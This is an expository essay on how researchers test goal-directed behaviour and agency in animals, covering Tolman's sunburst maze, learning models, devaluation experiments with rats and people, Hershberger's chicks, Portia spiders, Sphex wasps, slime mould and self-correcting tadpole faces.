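In 1929 the psychologist Karl Lashley reported that a couple of his trained rats had pushed back the cover of their maze near the start, climbed out and run across the top to the food. If they knew which way to go, they had learned something that no chain of turns or associations between alleys could have given them. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish properly tested whether rats learn the direction of food in 1946, using what psychologists now call the sunburst maze.

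The experimenters trained 56 rats to cross a round table and enter an alley on the far side. From there the path turned left, then right, then right again into a long straight run to the food. A lamp behind the food, the only light in the room, shone along this last stretch. After each rat had completed five full runs, they blocked the alley, took away the food box and added 18 straight paths radiating from the table. A rat repeating its old responses would probably choose a path next to the blocked alley, or perhaps one on the left, the direction of its first turn. If it knew where the food had been, it would choose Path 6, which ended about four inches from the old entrance to the food box.

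Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took Path 6 and nine took Path 1, the outermost path on the side where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 paths analysed, four or five would have taken each one.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, explain that the experimenters left the six leftmost paths out of these figures. Those paths were shorter than the others and led away from the food. If a rat chose one of them, the experimenters counted its second choice instead. They recorded a choice only when a rat ran to the end of a path. The rats all tried the blocked alley first, and took about three and a half minutes on average to choose a path.

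The best-known objection is that the lamp marked the place where the food had been. A rat that ran towards the light would also have taken Path 6. Tolman and his colleagues replied that such a rat should have been about as likely to choose the paths on either side, which few rats did. But it isn't clear how the lamp looked from each path, and they never moved the lamp to find out.

Other experimenters tested whether the light attracted the rats. In the most informative version that Duvelle and Grieves describe, Gentry and colleagues put the food and a light on one side of a round table and started the training path on the opposite side. When they blocked this path, most rats chose one of the paths next to it, although these led directly away from the light. Other experiments with movable lights also gave no sign that rats were drawn to them. So the lamp probably doesn't explain the original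 result, though these experiments didn't reproduce that result.

Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 sunburst experiments from 13 published studies, including the original and some with monkeys and people. In only 17 per cent of the experiments did subjects favour the short cut at a rate above chance. In 32 per cent they preferred a path next to the old one, and in 26 per cent they had no clear preference. Duvelle and Grieves considered the rats' breed, sex and training, the lighting and possible smells, but none of these explains the difference in results. Two groups of researchers closely copied the original apparatus and training, but their rats did not take the short cut.

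Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had 60 volunteers walk through a virtual copy of the maze to find a packet of crisps. Without a lamp above the goal, the volunteers did not favour the most direct path to it. With a lamp there during both training and testing, they were more likely to go in the right direction. When the experimenters moved the lamp to the other side before the test, the volunteers' choices followed neither the lamp nor the old location of the goal.

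Afterwards, Wilson and Wilson put their volunteers back at the centre of the maze and asked them to point to the goal. According to Duvelle and Grieves, the group that took the short cut most often pointed no more accurately than the others. So someone can know roughly where a goal is and still not take the short cut. Fear or curiosity may also have kept rats from taking it, because the test added an array of paths that most of them had never seen. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the sunburst maze is a poor test of cognitive maps, not that rats lack them. They think other evidence, including recordings from cells in the hippocampus, better supports the existence of these maps.

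### Three ways to learn a changing maze

The rats in the sunburst maze were tested once, in an unfamiliar place. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) used a maze that they changed so often that finding new routes became routine. The maze was a square platform made of 100 removable sections, with a hidden goal that never moved. Removing sections left gaps that the rats had to go round. Nine rats searched for chocolate milk in the real maze, and 18 people searched for a gold star, worth money, in a virtual copy. The rats and people went through the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each from different starting points and 45 seconds to reach the goal in each trial.

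The researchers ran three kinds of learning program in a simulation of the same maze. To see how the programs differ, suppose food is worth 1, and each step needed to reach it reduces its present value by a tenth. From a junction, a short route leads to the food in two steps and a long one in four. The short route is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and the long one 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A barrier then blocks the last step of the short route.

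A *model-free* learner stores only the value of each action in each place. At the junction it has 0.81 for the short route and 0.66 for the long one, with no record of where either leads. After meeting the barrier it lowers the value of the last step, but the short route's value at the junction changes only after further attempts, so until then the learner keeps setting off that way. This kind of learner is a good model of habit and needs very little calculation.

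A *model-based* learner stores which places connect to which, and where the food is. When it finds the barrier, it deletes the blocked connection and searches the remaining routes, so the next time it reaches the junction it takes the long one. The search takes more calculation as the number of possible routes grows, and the learner has to explore a new layout before its information about it is accurate.

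A *successor-representation* learner records, for each place, how much time it expects to spend in every other place afterwards, giving less weight to later visits. It values an option by multiplying these predictions by what each place is worth and adding up the results. If the food moves to a spot halfway along the long route, this learner only has to change what two places are worth. The long route is then worth 0.81 and the short one nothing, so it changes its choice at once, whereas a model-free learner has to relearn its values. But a barrier makes the predictions wrong, and the successor-representation learner has to correct them through experience.

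| After training, the experimenter | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the food to a familiar place, which the learner discovers | Relearns its values | Can switch at once | Switches at once |
| Blocks a path, which the learner discovers | Relearns its values | Corrects its predictions gradually | Switches at once |

In the simulated maze, the model-free learner often got stuck near a gap on its old route and reached the goal less often as the starting points became harder. The successor-representation learner went into dead ends at first but avoided them after a few trials. The model-based learner was the most successful of the three.

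De Cothi and colleagues compared each learner with the rats and people by taking it along the paths they had followed and calculating, at every step, how probable the next move was according to the learner's values. The successor representation gave the best account of 60 per cent of the rats' trials and 70 per cent of the people's. When the learners ran freely, it also produced the most similar routes overall. In the first five trials on a new layout, however, the people's routes were closer to those of the model-based learner.

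If the researchers had compared only how often each learner reached the goal, they would have picked the model-based learner as the best match for people. The order in which animals try routes and the mistakes they make contain information that a success rate leaves out. But the successor representation was the best of only three candidates, and another learner fitted better in four out of ten of the rats' trials. The rats also spent more time along the edges, perhaps for safety or to groom, and nothing in the learners' design favoured this.

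*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2025) describes a successor-representation model trained on the paths that real rodents took around square enclosures. Its units came to respond much like cells recorded in the subiculum, a brain region next to the hippocampus. This makes it more plausible that rodents store predictions of this kind, though it doesn't show that they use them to get round barriers.

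### Several mechanisms for one detour

Tolman and Honzik's result is evidence against the idea that the rats were simple model-free learners. When such a learner meets the barrier in the shared stretch and turns back, its stored value for Path 2 has not dropped, so it takes Path 2 and meets the barrier again. A simple successor-representation learner makes the same mistake, because it still predicts that Path 2 leads to the food.

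A learner that searches a map does better. In the simulation by Martinet and colleagues, a signal spreads backwards from the goal through a network of connected places, weakening as it goes. Barriers block the signal, so by following it where it is strongest, the simulated rat takes the shortest open route. The 40 simulated rats favoured Path 3, as the real rats had.

But this doesn't show that the real rats searched a map. The chain of associations that Bouchekioua and colleagues proposed also leads to Path 3. Even a model-free learner can choose Path 3 if it replays its memories between choices. After meeting the barrier, it gives the shared stretch a low value. If it then replays the step from Path 2 into that stretch, it lowers the value of Path 2 as well, without entering it. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that replay would help their own learners adapt faster, and recordings from the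 hippocampus suggest that rats do something similar.

The detour therefore rules out a fixed list of turns, and any learner that updates its estimate of a path only by taking it. The rat could still be searching a map, following a chain of associations or replaying memories. Someone who only wants to know whether the rat is heading for the food may not need to distinguish these, since all three adjust the route to what now leads there. But they would not all cope with the same new problems. An animal that relies on associations between familiar alleys, for instance, could not work out a direct line across ground it had never crossed.

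This is why it matters that so few animals took the short cut in the sunburst maze, though even a reliable short cut would have needed careful interpretation. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* (2021), in a test of a truly new route the animal must take the route on its first attempt, without having earned a reward for the same movements before and without any cue that it has learned to connect with the goal. The test must also rule out path integration, in which an animal tracks its own turns and distances and so knows the direction of a place it has left. One of the few groups that did prefer the short cut in the sunburst experiments was a group of four blind rats, which could not have seen a lamp but could have tracked their own movements.

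## Rats with devalued food and chicks with a retreating bowl

A rat that runs through a maze to food may not know what its running achieves. Animals tend to move towards food and things they associate with it, which psychologists call Pavlovian approach. Walking towards something normally brings it nearer, so a rat that is simply drawn to food will usually reach it. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review, mentions this as one reason why psychologists moved from mazes to levers. An experimenter can decide what pressing a lever does, and later change it.

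In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out what an experimenter must show before calling an animal's action intentional. The animal must act because it desires some outcome and believes that the action will give it access to that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson defended these requirements against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), complaining that people readily give intentional explanations even of sunflowers turning to the light. Dennett was happy to say that apple trees want to blossom in spring, but Heyes and Dickinson thought of beliefs and desires as real states inside an animal. They argued that this realist view would not be credible until someone could say when an intentional explanation is wrong.

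Each requirement needs its own intervention, as three imaginary rats show. All three press a lever that has been earning them food.

| Why the rat presses | The food becomes unattractive | Food comes as often without pressing |
|---|---|---|
| It believes that pressing brings food, and wants food | Presses less | Presses less |
| The sight of the lever triggers a habit | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing, at least at first |
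| It is drawn to a lever it associates with food | Presses less | Keeps pressing |

Making the food unattractive doesn't distinguish the first rat from the third. Breaking the link between pressing and food does, but a habit may also weaken gradually once pressing no longer produces food, so either the first rat or the second could show a slow decline in pressing.

Real rats can also pass one test and fail the other. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* (2014) describes an experiment in which some trained rats received a drug, MK-801, in connection with a session meant to reactivate their memory of lever pressing. These rats still pressed less when the food lost its value, but they did not seem to respond to changes in what pressing brought about. Rats given only salt water responded to both changes. The researchers suggest that the drugged rats may have been pressing out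 of Pavlovian attraction.

### Pellets that made rats ill

Adams and Dickinson published the classic test of desire in 1981. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever, and received a second kind whether or not they pressed it. The experimenters then injected one group with lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, after they ate the earned food, and the other group after they ate the free food. After several pairings of a food with illness, rats eat less of that food.

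The rats could then press the lever again, but neither food arrived. Those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. A general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't easily explain the difference, because both groups had become ill after eating a food they had been given there. They differed in whether that food was the one they had earned by pressing.

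If the lever had kept delivering food during the test, a rat that pressed out of habit might have slowed down too. Suppose the rat is a model-free learner, which stores only the value of each action, and training has given pressing a value of 0.8. Falling ill after a meal doesn't change that value, because the rat wasn't pressing at the time. But if pressing then produced pellets the rat now found disgusting, each pellet would lower the value until the rat stopped. Without pellets, the rat can't learn in this way that pressing has become a bad idea, so it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

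The test doesn't show that the rat has anything as elaborate as a human belief. The rat would also press less if it had only learned to associate pressing with the pellet, and the pellet with feeling sick. But if pressing were a habit triggered by the lever alone, the rat would keep pressing as much as before.

An animal can also fail the test because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have learned, while hungry, to work for sugar solution. Making the rats thirsty instead doesn't affect how they work for the solution unless they have previously drunk it while thirsty, even though one would expect thirst to change how much they value it. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats weren't working for the solution, when in fact they just hadn't learned what it was like to drink it when thirsty.

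In 1981, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less but did not stop entirely. In his lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill asks why devaluation reduced the pressing if it was a habit, and why any pressing remained if it was goal-directed. He answers that habitual and goal-directed processes can both influence the same action. Dickinson similarly suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. So the question of whether a rat's pressing is goal-directed may have no yes-or-no answer, even for one rat at one time.

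### The same press as a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing the lever after the experimenters had devalued the food. They made the same movement as rats with less training, but their pressing no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

In 1985 Dickinson argued that long training leads to habit only indirectly. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how pressing more or less affects its food supply. If he is right, a rat should also form a habit quickly when changes in its rate of pressing make little difference to how much food it gets.

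Suppose one lever delivers a pellet for every ten presses. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets two pellets a minute, and at 40 presses it gets four. A second lever delivers a pellet for the first press after each minute has passed, so the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either speed. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022) note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that rats become insensitive to devaluation sooner with levers of the second kind. They also describe mice that learned to press the same lever for the same pellets under both arrangements, with each arrangement in a different setting. These mice could switch between goal-directed and habitual pressing depending on where they were.

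### Free food

To test whether an animal's action depends on a belief about what the action causes, an experimenter can change how much the action affects the outcome. Suppose that in any second a rat has a 5 per cent chance of food if it presses a lever and none if it doesn't. The experimenter can make food equally likely whether or not the rat presses, or more likely when it doesn't, without making the food any less attractive.

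| Arrangement | Chance of food with a press | Chance without a press | Difference made by pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 0% | +5 points |
| Contingency degradation | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Omission | 0% | 5% | −5 points |

Psychologists call the second arrangement contingency degradation, where "contingency" means the dependence of the food on the action. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal that has learned to press a lever for a reward usually presses less once the same reward also comes without pressing. The lever still works as well as before, so a rat that considered only what followed each press would have no reason to press less.

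Free food might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy eating. One way to deal with this is to train two actions. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* (2018) describes rats trained both to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The experimenters degraded the contingency for only one action, then let the rats choose between the two with no food arriving. A rat that was merely full should do less of both, whereas one that had learned which action was now pointless should favour the other.

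### Walking away to get closer

The omission arrangement is more demanding because the animal has to stop doing what used to work. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, the psychologist Wayne Hershberger (1986) tested a version of it on 40 hungry chicks that had learned to eat from a cup. Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world, where Alice has to walk the other way to approach something, inspired the design. As each chick walked along a straight alley, light sensors tracked its shadow and a motor moved the cup in the same direction.

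For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, in the same direction. If a chick is g centimetres from the cup and steps x centimetres towards it, and the cup moves m times as far, the new distance is g + (m − 1)x. With m = 2, a chick 20 centimetres away that steps 5 centimetres towards the cup ends up 25 centimetres away. If it steps 5 centimetres away from the cup instead, the cup follows and the gap shrinks to 15 centimetres. For the other chicks, m was a half. Their cup also moved, but they could reach it by walking towards it, twice as far as usual.

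In each of these groups, half the chicks saw only the cup move, while the other half saw everything in view move with it. The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial to reach the cup.

| What moved | Success when the cup moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and everything in view | 94% | 22% |

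The unsuccessful chicks were trying to reach the food. Some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned off the motor at the end of the experiment, every group reached the cup in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks could walk well enough and still wanted the food. Yet after a hundred trials most of them had not learned to get it reliably by walking away from the cup.

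Chick No. 3, whose whole surroundings moved, did much better than the others, succeeding in 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways, stretched its neck so that it was looking above the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape on the wall was straight ahead, which meant that the cup was too. Then it lowered its head and ate. But if it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

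### What the chicks wanted and what they could do about it

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, the critics Heyes and Dickinson were answering, had suggested that the chicks might still reasonably have believed that approaching the cup would get them food. The chicks had reached it in about 30 per cent of trials, which was perhaps enough to sustain the belief.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. It pecked at the signal, as pigeons do, but each peck now cancelled the food. When the pigeon eventually stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, it should have become less inclined to peck when food arrived without pecking, but that was when it started pecking again.

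When the cup moved alone, every chick got better at reaching it and then worse. Hershberger explained that these chicks first learned to walk to a piece of tape that marked where the cup would meet them, and then began turning towards the cup too early. Some walked away from it, pecking at the wall, then suddenly turned and lunged. This looks like an attempt to outwit the cup, which makes it harder to say that the chicks learned nothing about how to get it. But the chicks kept undoing their own success by chasing the cup, as Heyes and Dickinson would expect if their approach did not depend on a belief about its effects.

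Hershberger still attributed intentions to the chicks. In his view, a chick intends to see the cup get larger, and its legs automatically act to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. The chick can choose what to approach but not which movements to use. Reversing the effect of those movements turns negative feedback into positive feedback, just as swapping the wires from a torpedo's two microphones would make it steer further and further from its target.

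The chick is pursuing a goal by Hershberger's standard, but its approach is not an intentional action by Heyes and Dickinson's. Both can be right, because the chick adjusts to where the cup is but not to the effect of its own walking. Its failure doesn't show that it lacks beliefs about other things, or that an older bird would fail. These chicks were at most two weeks old and had grown up in tiny cages.

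A detour test would probably not reveal this limitation. An animal that goes round a fence approaches the end of the fence and then the food, and at each stage walking towards something still brings the animal nearer to it. Hershberger compared the chick's task to a detour when only the cup moved, because the chick could have walked straight to the tape. Heyes and Dickinson argued that evolution makes much unthinking behaviour look rational in natural conditions, so experimenters have to create unnatural ones. For a similar reason, a recent causal definition of agency covers changes to the effects of actions as well as changes to where things are.

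A detour test can also fail to detect a lack of desire. A model-free learner that replays its memories may take the correct detour to food, but if the food made it ill somewhere else, it would still take the same detour the next day. Only devaluation would reveal that its route was no longer related to what it wanted.

### Five attempts to give people habits

William James noticed that people sometimes take out their own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. Until 2018, only one experiment (Tricomi and colleagues, 2009) had shown that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, though habits like the one James described ought to be easy to produce in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five further attempts.

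| What people did | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earphone |
| Pressed keys to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
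| Pressed keys for sweets or corn chips | 1 day | 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressed keys for sweets or popcorn | 1 day | 3 days | The same |

All five failed to show that longer training made people more habitual. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the electrode that still worked. With the corn chips, the group that trained for three days had pressed an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups showed a similar shift away from the snack they had just eaten.

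These failures don't show that people lack habits. Unplugging an electrode, or announcing that some coins have lost their value, makes the change obvious and prompts people to think about what they are doing. Watson and colleagues add that rats don't form habits either if they learn more than one action, each with its own outcome. People in all five experiments learned at least two responses, so the design may have kept them attentive to the outcomes. But then the test is a poor guide to everyday habits, which people form despite having many choices.

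The failures also matter for research on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who tend to do worse on devaluation tests. Researchers had often attributed this to unusually strong habits. But if more practice doesn't affect healthy people's results, the cause may instead be weak goal-directed control, as de Wit and colleagues suggest.

### When devaluation makes no difference

The same doubt applies to rats. Watson and colleagues point out that researchers usually infer a habit when devaluing the food has no effect, but that an animal may keep pressing for devalued food because it is confused or exploring. In a test without food, all the rats eventually stop pressing, so researchers who count presses over a long period may miss a difference that was clear at the start.

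Small experiments make the inference from no difference to habit even weaker. Suppose a test uses so few rats that it would detect goal-directed pressing only 40 per cent of the time, and would give a false positive 5 per cent of the time if the rats were pressing out of habit. Finding no difference then has a probability of 0.6 if the rats are goal-directed and 0.95 if they are pressing out of habit, so it multiplies the odds in favour of habit by only about 1.6. With enough rats to detect goal-directed pressing 90 per cent of the time, the same finding would multiply the odds by 9.5.

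Averages can mislead in the other direction. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which about two thirds of the people responded almost as much for a devalued food as for a valued one. The other third responded much less for the devalued food, which was enough to make the whole group look goal-directed.

There is better evidence for habits than the absence of a devaluation effect. If experimenters disable one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, a rat's pressing becomes insensitive to devaluation. If they disable a neighbouring part in a rat that already has the habit, its pressing becomes sensitive again. Confusion would not explain the second result, since disabling part of a confused rat's brain should hardly make it better at pursuing what it wants.

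Researchers have also begun to induce habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that people played in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a task that produced inflexible responses within a session of about an hour. The researchers excluded about half the participants from one version and 30 per cent from another, partly because some found ways to play without responding freely. They had not yet checked whether people who responded inflexibly in the task also had stronger habits in everyday life.

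## Spiders, wasps, slime mould and tadpoles

A detour test requires less than a devaluation test, so researchers can try it on creatures with tiny brains or none. If these creatures pass, either agency is more common than most people assume, or a detour is weaker evidence of agency than James thought.

### A spider on a tower

*Portia* is a genus of tropical jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in their victims' own webs. They have excellent eyesight and brains that would fit on a pinhead. In the wild they sometimes walk more than a metre to reach their prey, starting in the wrong direction. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether they can pick, from two such routes, the one that leads to prey.

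Each spider started on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two dishes at the ends of bent metal rods, with a dead spider hanging just above one of them. To reach a dish, it had to climb down, cross the floor to the pole where that rod began, and walk along the rod. In some of the 12 layouts, the correct pole was on the far side of the cylinder from the prey, and in some the spider had to pass the wrong pole first. The experimenters recorded which pole it touched first.

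| What might have guided the spider | How the experimenters dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Seeing the prey on the way | The rim of the dish hid the prey from the floor and from the first part of the rod |
| The smell of the prey | They soaked the dead spider in alcohol and coated it with adhesive |
| A trail left by an earlier spider | They wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests |
| A preference for one pole | They chose at random which dish had the prey, and compared choices within the same apparatus |
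| Practice | Every spider grew up in the laboratory and took only one test |

The 12 layouts formed six pairs, which differed only in which dish had the prey. In five pairs, the prey's position significantly affected which pole the spiders chose. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either pole when the prey was in one of the dishes. Spiders on the wrong route were also more likely to give up, and almost half of them did so at the top of the first pole. Spiders couldn't see the prey from there on either route, and Tarsitano and Jackson did not know how those on the wrong route could tell it was wrong.

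Many spiders chose neither pole, especially around midday. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only five of 64 touched a pole. Wild *Portia* are most active in the early morning and late afternoon, so the midday spiders were probably just reluctant to hunt. An experimenter who tested them only during those midday hours might have concluded that these spiders can't make detours.

Cross and Jackson (2016) found in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* that all 15 species they tested, *Portia* and some of its relatives, chose the correct route significantly more often than the wrong one. This time the experimenters emptied both boxes at the ends of the routes while the spider was climbing down, so it could no longer see or smell any prey. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) report in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that 251 spiders took the correct path and 15 took the wrong one.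 National Geographic (2016) reported that spiders on the wrong path often paused.

The choice also depends on whether a detour is needed and what is at the end of it. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019) reports that the spiders took a direct causeway to the prey if there was one and a detour if there wasn't, but never made the detour for pieces of leaf.

Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* plans its route using an inner representation. They think it may be what Dennett called a Popperian creature, which works out what to do before doing it, whereas a Skinnerian creature has to learn by trying things out. But the plan could be modest. A spider might follow the rod with its eyes from the prey back to the pole, and then remember only which pole to walk to. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for simple rules based on the direction of the route, found none, and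 suggested studying how the spider scans the scene.

Even this modest plan would be more than a reaction to prey. The prey had disappeared, so the spider could not simply head for it by sight and would have to use what it had seen from the tower.

### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

Dennett often used another small hunter, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, to make the opposite point. The female paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. The story goes that one wasp did this forty times.

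The American engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in 1963, and Dennett used it for about thirty years. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett discussed the fear that people might be sphexish too, in ways that are harder to notice.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre tested another colony of the same species, and those wasps began taking the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Wooldridge's apparent source was a popular biology book from 1931. In the same paragraph as Fabre's result, it reported that the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham had found a wasp that behaved less automatically. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' finding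 and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, but those in another colony soon stopped |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | An American *Sphex* | One wasp, tested on three days, repeated the visit at most seven times |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp dropped the visit |
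| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | Great golden digger wasp | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times and 10 took the prey in sooner |

Brockmann's other nine wasps gave up looking for the prey or failed to finish for other reasons. So some wasps repeat themselves many times, but not all of them do.

The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it helped because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so they have to learn a new movement before they can skip the visit. One of his wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

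The wasp species that repeated the visit up to twenty times also shows the most flexible behaviour that Keijzer describes. These wasps look after several nests at once and inspect each one before bringing more food. Baerends and his wife replaced some burrows with plaster nests that they could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. A wasp adjusted how much food she brought according to what she had found when she inspected the nest, and the effect of a single visit could last until the next day. We can learn little about this ability from the cricket test, which covers only how a wasp gets her prey into the burrow.

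Even in Wooldridge's version, the wasp finds her cricket and brings it back every time. She is persistent, in Nagel's sense, in getting the cricket to the entrance, and rigid only in what she does next.

Keijzer gives two explanations for the story's popularity. One is that people with opposing views can use it. Fabre, who rejected evolution, thought it showed that insects lack real minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. The other is that we stop seeing something as an agent when we can control it. In a 2003 experiment, displays that usually looked alive no longer did when viewers could start them at will.

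This second tendency could mislead anyone who tests for agency by intervening. An experimenter can control which way mouse B turns in the T-shaped maze by moving the cheese, but this control is the evidence that the mouse is following the cheese. The wasp's forty repeats look mechanical because it did the same thing each time, even though it never got the cricket inside.

### A trail of slime

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no brain or nerves. It creeps towards food and leaves a trail of clear slime behind it. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues gave it a problem that engineers use to test robots. They put a U-shaped barrier between the slime mould and a well of sugar solution, with the open end facing the slime mould. Sugar spread through the jelly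 under the barrier and drew the slime mould into the U, but the slime mould could not cross the barrier's dry surface.

On clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds (96 per cent) reached the sugar within 120 hours. On jelly that other slime moulds had coated with slime, only eight of 24 (33 per cent) did. The coating hid each slime mould's own trail, and those on coated jelly spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored.

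Reid and colleagues repeated the test without a barrier to check whether the coating made slime moulds slower or worse at detecting sugar. They found no significant difference between the two surfaces in speed or in the time taken to reach the sugar, and only one slime mould on each surface failed to reach it. The coating therefore interfered with getting out of the trap, not with the attraction to food.

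In another test, slime moulds chose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze with the same food at both ends. When one arm was coated with slime, 39 of 40 took the clean one. When both were coated, they took either arm, so they avoid slime when they have an alternative but will cross it otherwise.

A grid can show how this simple preference produces a detour. Suppose the amount of sugar in each square equals its row number. The trap is three squares wide, with its opening at row 5, its back wall just above row 7 and the food further up. A creature that always moves to the neighbouring square with the most sugar enters along the middle column and climbs to row 7. It then moves back and forth along the back wall for ever.

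Now suppose it prefers squares it hasn't visited, and among those chooses the one with the most sugar. From the middle of row 7 it goes to the left-hand corner. The only unvisited squares it can reach from there lead down the left side through rows 6 and 5 to row 4, outside the trap. Two more steps to the left take it past the end of the side wall, and then it can climb towards the food. Nothing in this creature represents the trap or the way round it. A real slime mould spreads out instead of moving from square to square, but it can get out for the same reason.

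The slime mould can leave the barrier and reach its goal by a longer route, which James's filings could not do, so it is goal-directed to a greater degree than they are. But its rule of avoiding its own trail should also cause mistakes. If an experimenter put new food where the slime mould had already explored, the trail would tend to keep it away, whereas a spider that had seen the food arrive might go straight back. The detour alone doesn't distinguish a creature that avoids its own trail from one that plans, but an experiment of this kind could.

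### Faces that correct themselves

The biologist Michael Levin has extended this way of thinking to systems that don't move towards anything in ordinary space. In 2012 he, Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams reported that tadpoles of the African clawed frog can correct some facial abnormalities. They produced the abnormalities by interfering with a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes, then tracked the tadpoles' faces and found that many became more normal as the tadpoles grew.

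Levin argues in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that organs that start in the wrong place take new paths, and travel different distances as needed, to form a normal face. If development were a fixed list of movements, a misplaced eye would move by the usual amount and end up in the wrong place. He describes the process as navigation through "morphospace", the space of possible body shapes, past obstacles where a less capable system would get stuck.

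In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) produced abnormal faces in four other ways and examined the tadpoles' cartilage at an early and a later stage.

| Treatment | What the researchers counted | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, a drug | Severe defects | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe defects | 24% | 12% |
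| Blocking a gene needed for cartilage | Noticeable defects | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551, another drug | Severe defects | 90–98% | 90–98% |

In the thioridazine group, the average angle of the nostrils was also more than 10 degrees from normal at first and less than 3 degrees later. The tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551 often lacked pieces of cartilage, and Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape cartilage but can't make missing pieces.

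Another limit is that a tadpole's face corrects itself after some disturbances but not others. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that facial defects caused by the drug ivermectin persisted or got worse. The lower jaw, for example, became narrower with age.

A marble also reaches one place from many starting points, so the tadpoles' recovery alone doesn't show that they are doing anything more. Pinet and colleagues mention that the facial cartilage of untreated tadpoles also becomes less varied as they approach metamorphosis. The process that reduces these ordinary differences might also correct the larger ones.

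Levin gives a better example, the kidney tubules of newts. If a newt's cells are abnormally large, fewer of them join to make a tubule of the usual size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to make the tube. Joining and bending are physically different processes, but they have the resulting tubule in common. This comes close to meeting Bennett's unity condition, which the marble fails because it does the same thing every time.

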